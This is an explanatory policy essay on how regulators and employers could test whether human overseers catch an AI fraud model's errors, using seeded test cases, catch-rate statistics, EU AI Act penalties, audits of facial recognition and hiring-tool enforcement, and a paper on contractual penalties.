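Suppose an inspector visits the benefits office to find out whether its caseworkers can catch the fraud model's mistakes. She can quickly check the training records to see who attended which course, but to learn whether a caseworker would dismiss a wrong flag on a man in a hostel, she has to see how the caseworker handles such a flag.

### Checklists and performance tests

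Langer and colleagues describe two extremes of compliance testing. In a checklist audit, the auditor ticks off items from Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record which wrong outputs the overseers detect and whether they override them correctly.

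A checklist is cheap, but the office can satisfy the item on training with a course certificate, even if the caseworker remembers little of the course. Adding items, such as the overseer's qualifications or the maximum length of a shift, has limited value, and Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit, or whether signs of poor oversight should trigger a new one.

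An empirical test measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires people who can design a study and interpret the results. The results may not apply elsewhere, since an inspector can't infer how well a caseworker handles benefit claims from how well a radiologist reads scans. They may also go out of date when the supplier updates the model or the office replaces the caseworker.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test only where the checklist gives no clear answer. This would save money, but an office with perfect paperwork and inattentive overseers might never be tested. To catch such offices, an authority could also test a few at random.

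Neither method works well for decisions with no agreed right answer, such as whether hiring software treated a group fairly.

Technical standards could settle part of this. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting a framework on trustworthy AI, and the international bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard on human oversight (42105). Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete criteria, almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available. The amended Act also obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which requires competent overseers. A standard or guideline that specified a minimum number of test cases would be much harder to satisfy with a certificate than one that only repeated Article 14.

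### How airports test their screeners

Airports already test overseers during ordinary work, using a method called threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of the X-rays. If she stops the bag, she sees a message that the threat was fictitious, and she checks the bag again without the added image. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message showing what she missed. The software records the result, so managers can see how often each screener detects each kind of threat.

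The screener does not know which bags contain a test, so the results should reflect her normal performance better than a written exam would. She gets feedback straight away, so the test also gives her the kind of practice that helped the control-room students.

False alarms are harder to score at an airport. When a screener stops a bag with no fictitious threat in it, she may have made a mistake, or she may have seen an object that needed a closer look. An office that uses old cases can avoid this problem because it already knows the right answers.

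### Seeded errors in the benefits office

Suppose the invented office's five caseworkers each review 100 of its 500 flags a month. The office takes closed claims that the model wrongly flagged, changes the names and dates, and adds about one a week to each caseworker's queue. After three months, each caseworker has received 14 seeded errors among about 300 real flags. A caseworker catches an error by dismissing the flag.

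If her true catch rate is *p*, and her chance of catching each error is the same and independent of the others, then

chance of catching all *n* errors = *p*ⁿ

The office's caseworkers currently dismiss 280 of the 350 wrong flags each month, or 80 per cent. A caseworker with that catch rate would have about a 4.4 per cent chance (0.8¹⁴) of catching all 14 seeded errors. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a caseworker does better than 80 per cent. It is weaker evidence if the manager picks out the best score after seeing all five, because five caseworkers with a true rate of 80 per cent would have a 20 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect score between them by luck.

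The number of files needed rises quickly with the standard the office wants to show. Throughout the table, the chance that someone at the stated rate would do this well is at most 5 per cent.

| To show a catch rate above | Files needed with no misses | Files needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

At about one file a week, 59 files would take more than a year. The office could instead give 12 files to each of the five caseworkers and combine the results. If they caught all 60, the inspector would have good evidence that their average rate was above 95 per cent, but not that each caseworker's rate was.

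A short test is better at exposing a serious weakness than at proving excellence. If a caseworker misses 7 of the 14 files, her manager can be fairly sure that something is wrong, because someone who usually catches 80 per cent would miss that many only about 1 per cent of the time.

However, a caseworker who dismissed every flag would also catch all 14 errors. The office therefore has to include correct flags, taken from claims that turned out to be fraudulent. With 14 of each, a caseworker who dismisses every flag scores 14 on the wrong flags and 0 on the correct ones, and one who upholds every flag scores the reverse. The office also needs separate test files for unflagged claims, as it did in training.

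Researchers have not agreed on how to combine the two scores. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They found several competing measures and rejected the simplest, how often people agree with the AI. Only 2 of the 22 experiments involved experts or regular AI users, so a regulator can't use this research to set a pass mark for professionals.

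The review also gives regulators a reason to test outcomes instead of prescribing methods. Seven of the experiments reported that the measure tested, such as an explanation or a different screen, helped people rely on the AI appropriately. Five reported a negative effect, and six reported no clear effect. An inspector therefore can't assume that a measure helps just because an office has installed it.

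### What such a test costs

Testing five caseworkers on 14 wrong and 14 correct flags each requires 140 files. If each file takes 20 minutes to prepare and 5 minutes to check, the office spends about 58 hours a quarter. Several offices that use the same model could share the files, and the supplier could build the test into its software. Even so, it would be unreasonable to require this test for low-stakes uses, such as a bakery's cake captions.

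The test also takes time from real claimants, because the caseworkers could have checked 140 real claims in the same 12 hours. If an office adds test files without reducing the quota, it may lower the performance it is trying to measure.

A badly designed test could harm claimants. If the office put a false flag on a live claim and the caseworker upheld it, an honest person would lose a payment because of the test. The office should use only closed or invented claims, and its software should block any letters or payment changes that result from a test. The office should also remove identifying details from the closed claims, because those claimants never agreed to their use in testing.

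Seeded errors could also make caseworkers trust the model less, as Bainbridge warned, but in the invented office the effect would be small because about 70 per cent of flags are already wrong. The effect would be larger with a much better model. If only 5 per cent of its flags were wrong, a caseworker who saw 40 real flags a month would see 2 wrong ones, and adding 5 seeded errors would raise the share of wrong flags to about 16 per cent. The office would have to tell her the true error rate, or she would learn to dismiss too many correct flags. Mixing correct test files with the wrong ones doesn't solve this unless most of the test files are correct.

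Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. A seeded file might have an old form number, a telephone number that nobody answers, or a story that a colleague remembers. A caseworker who spots these signs could score perfectly and be no better with real claims. The office can check for this by comparing the time she spends on test files and real ones, and by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of her real decisions. Rechecking is slower and more expensive, because someone has to establish the truth in each case, but she can't prepare for it.

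The temptation to cheat depends on what the office does with the results. If a caseworker needed 12 out of 14 on both kinds of flag to keep her job, someone who scores at the office's current average would pass only about one time in three. A manager who used the scores that way would punish people for bad luck, and staff would soon start warning each other about the test files. The scores are more useful for finding kinds of claim that several caseworkers get wrong.

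An office may also be afraid to test because a claimant's lawyer can ask for the results, such as a record showing that caseworkers miss one wrong flag in five. Lawmakers who want offices to test would have to require or reward testing.

### Fines under the AI Act

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the amended Article 99 and has the fullest text of the Act's penalties. The maximum fine depends on which duty is breached.

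| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| User organisation fails to assign competent, trained overseers (Article 26) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Supplier fails in its duties for high-risk systems, including instructions and oversight design (Article 16) | The same |
| Original supplier fails to share information, including known failure modes, with a company that makes its system high-risk (Article 25) | The same, since July 2026 |
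| Anyone gives an authority false or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Provider or deployer does nothing about AI literacy (Article 4) | No general EU maximum; national law decides |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a recruitment agency with a turnover of €4 million would face at most €120,000 for using untrained overseers. Authorities must also consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, and which technical and organisational measures the organisation had taken. An office with an honest record of its tests with seeded errors could use it to argue for a lower fine, which gives the office some reason to test.

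Lawyers have disagreed about the last row. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the paragraphs of Article 99 that set the amounts of fines do not mention Article 4. Cabral concluded that authorities could not fine an organisation under the Act for a failure of literacy alone and could use only their other enforcement powers, and called it strange to create an obligation without a fine.

Article 99 sets no fixed fine for breaching Article 4, but its general paragraph does cover such breaches. In the version that has applied since July 2026, that paragraph requires each EU country to lay down penalties, which may include fines, for "any infringement" by operators. The Act's definition of "operator", reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes both providers and deployers. Because each country sets its own penalties, one may punish a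 breach of Article 4 with a fine and another with a warning.

Some suppliers face stricter enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, as the makers of the best-known chatbots do. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for infringing any provision that applies to them, even one that is not on the usual list of provisions that carry fines. The Office could therefore fine a chatbot maker for neglecting its own staff's AI literacy, but not a bakery that uses the chatbot.

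The AI Office's inspectors may also question staff on the premises and record the answers. An inspector could ask an engineer how the company's system fails, instead of asking the company for a certificate.

Under Article 4, national authorities are less likely to test what staff know. They have been able to enforce the article since 3 August 2026, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarised the Commission's questions and answers on AI literacy. Under the same guidance, employers need not measure their employees' knowledge, although doing so might be useful. The Bundesnetzagentur adds that employers do not need regular advance checks by the authorities. The authorities will therefore probably investigate after a complaint or an accident, and concentrate on records.

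Oddly, this gives the bakery's owner a good reason to tell the truth about training but little reason to provide any. If the authority asks about training and she invents a course, she risks the fixed fine for misleading information. If she admits that nobody has been trained, she faces only whatever national law provides for Article 4.

The benefits office may escape fines, because each country decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. The man in the hostel can complain to the authority under Article 85, and it must take his complaint into account. But the duty to provide competent overseers does not apply yet.

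### Lawsuits, contracts and licences

People harmed by an untrained overseer may be able to sue without waiting for a regulator to act. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* mentions private lawsuits as a possible result of neglecting AI literacy. In a negligence claim, the lack of training would be evidence that the employer had been careless.

The claimant would usually also have to show that the carelessness caused his loss. If the court asks what would probably have happened with training, he needs evidence that training prevents more than half of such mistakes. Practice with a failing aid might meet that standard, since it prevented nearly four in five such mistakes in one control-room experiment, but the short text about ChatGPT that researchers gave to pupils would not. A claimant should therefore name the training the employer failed to provide,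 because a court could reasonably find that a short, general course would have made no difference.

Evidence may become easier to get. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* lists several changes in EU law, including the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs, which suppliers and user organisations must retain for at least six months. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The presumption helps people who sue a supplier over a defective product more than people who sue an office over an inattentive caseworker. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

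Buyers can demand more than the law requires. Before signing a contract, the benefits office could require a new failure notice with every version of the model, software that accepts seeded files, and the right to withhold payment until caseworkers have reached an agreed score in a trial. The supplier would then have a reason to make wrong flags easy to recognise. Small councils and small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

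A licence can prevent harm because people must show they can do a job before they start. Pilots had to practise specific failures in a simulator before they could fly the 737 MAX again. Licensing suits jobs in which many people use the same equipment and a mistake can kill. It would be a poor fit for office workers whose AI assistant changes every few months, because examiners would struggle to keep the test up to date.

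Courts can also impose duties on one organisation after a failure. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, sued the city and settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and changes to how its police use the technology. Police may no longer arrest someone or put them in a photo line-up solely because of a match. They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of false matches for people of colour. The city also agreed to review cases going back to 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

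The settlement is more specific than the general training laws because it names a failure mode and restricts what officers may do when they receive a match. It also protects people even if an officer has forgotten the course. But it covers only one city, the court can enforce it for only four years, and Williams got it more than four years after his arrest. A settlement also requires a victim who knows the software was involved.

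### What happened when auditors looked

Two American audits show how training and disclosure duties can fail even when nobody openly refuses to comply. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) that all seven law enforcement agencies it reviewed had started using commercial and non-profit facial recognition services without requiring any training. The six with usable data ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement.

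The FBI told internal reviewers that certain staff must take training before using one service, but it only recommended the training. Of the 196 staff who had used the service, 10 had completed it. The reviewers, who were supposed to judge whether the FBI's use of the service met its ethical and privacy standards, therefore had wrong information about one of the main safeguards. Homeland Security Investigations did require training, and many staff had taken it, but nobody regularly checked whether everyone had.

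The audit led to changes. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. By June 2024, Homeland Security Investigations allowed only trained staff to get an account with the service, and it reviews the accounts every year. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire, told staff to stop using such services, and created a course for anyone who might use them later. GAO has closed all its recommendations on training, but two privacy recommendations to the Justice Department were still open in January 2026.

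Linking an account to a course is a cheap and effective way to enforce attendance, because an employee who skips the course can't log in, but attendance is not evidence of competence. GAO counted who had completed training but did not measure whether trained staff accepted fewer false matches, so its audit cannot show that training would have improved the 60,000 searches. An agency could also require account holders to pass a test containing deliberately planted false matches before it renews their accounts.

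New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, fared worse. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and had received only two about automated hiring tools in about two years. When auditors rang the city's helpline with questions about such tools, staff misdirected 75 per cent of the calls.

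The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These are only potential cases because an outsider can't always tell whether a company uses a tool that the law covers. But a few borderline cases can't explain such a large difference, which suggests that the inspectors needed training too.

Complaints are a particularly poor way to enforce a duty to notify people. An applicant who never receives the notice doesn't know that software rejected her, so she has no reason to complain. A company that sends no notice may get fewer complaints than one that sends a confusing notice. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although they can add up if a company uses a tool for months.

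### Could a contractual penalty prove that oversight works?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (September 2026) starts from the claim that neither a client nor a regulator can see whether human oversight is effective. It looks for a solution in contractual penalties that companies agree to pay each other, rather than in fines. Its author runs a compliance consultancy and declares that interest in the paper.

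Suppose two firms sell audits drafted by AI, and both promise that experts check every audit, but only the first firm's experts can catch errors. If each firm has to pay its client a large sum whenever an error gets through, the promise will cost the second firm far more. If the sum is set so that only the first firm can afford to make the promise, clients can take the promise as evidence of good oversight.

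The payment may have to exceed the client's loss, because clients can't prove every failure. If a client can prove only half of them, each payment must be twice the loss to cover it on average. In the paper, the necessary multiple of the loss is

multiple = 1 ÷ [θ × (1 − s)]

where θ is the basic chance of proving an error, and s is the share of that chance lost because the checker relies on the same AI model as the producer and so repeats its mistakes. With θ at 0.85 and s at 0.4, the multiple is about 1.96, so a €100,000 loss would call for a payment of about €196,000.

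Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large. American courts generally limit agreed damages to roughly the amount of the loss. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a payment is out of all proportion to a "legitimate interest" of the party who receives it. The paper supposes that keeping human experts capable could be such an interest, but that a court would recognise it only if the penalty could distinguish firms with good oversight from those with bad oversight in that kind of case. This makes the argument circular, because a large penalty can do that only if people already expect courts to enforce it.

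The paper describes the circle with a second formula:

next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × F(m)

Here m is the multiple that people now expect courts to enforce, and F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple would be enough. The 3 comes from an English dispute in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one. If people expect a multiple of 2, it is enough in about 46 per cent of cases, and the next expectation is 2.38, which then rises to 4. If they expect 1.5, it is enough in about 1 per cent of cases, and the next expectation is 1.03, which then falls to 1. The turning point between rising and falling expectations is 1.77.

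Some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their policies in January 2026. A firm without cover can't credibly promise a large payment, so courts would see no useful penalty to protect, and expectations could fall below the turning point. They would then stay low even after insurers offered cover again. A computer has checked the logical core of this argument, including the proof that expectations below the turning point stay there unless conditions become better than they were before the shock. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may not be true.

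The weakest claim is probably that a regulator can verify oversight no better than a client can. This is true of an inspector who reads attendance records, but not of one who plants 59 errors and counts how many the overseers catch. The test is expensive and has to be repeated, especially since the paper expects people's ability to decline as the AI improves, but it reveals much of the hidden ability. A client could write the same test into the contract. Penalties would still be useful for failures that nobody thought to test for.

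The paper acknowledges that no decided case supports its assumption about courts. There is also reason to doubt the circle, because a company that uses a high-risk system will have a legal duty to assign competent overseers, whether or not penalties distinguish good firms from bad ones. The company could tell a court that this duty gives it a legitimate interest in a supplier's competence. If the court agreed, it would not need to look at the rest of the market, and the fall to simple compensation would not follow. The paper lists evidence of this kind among the things that would refute it.

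The numbers are mainly illustrative. A dispute about loan interest is weak evidence of what a court would allow for poor oversight of AI, and other plausible inputs put the turning point anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. Companies can also avoid the rule on penalties by wording the payment as a price adjustment, such as a lower fee for work that contains errors. The paper shows that the harm from a hostile court cannot exceed the cost of drafting such a contract, which for a large company may be a few hours of a lawyer's time.

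For the benefits office, a penalty clause would matter mainly if the office paid an outside firm to check the flags. The firm would then lose money whenever it upheld a flag on an honest claimant and someone proved the mistake. It might respond by hiring better reviewers or by dismissing nearly every flag, so the contract would also have to penalise missed fraud. The man in the hostel is not a party to the contract, so the penalty would go to the office unless the contract reserved some of it for him.
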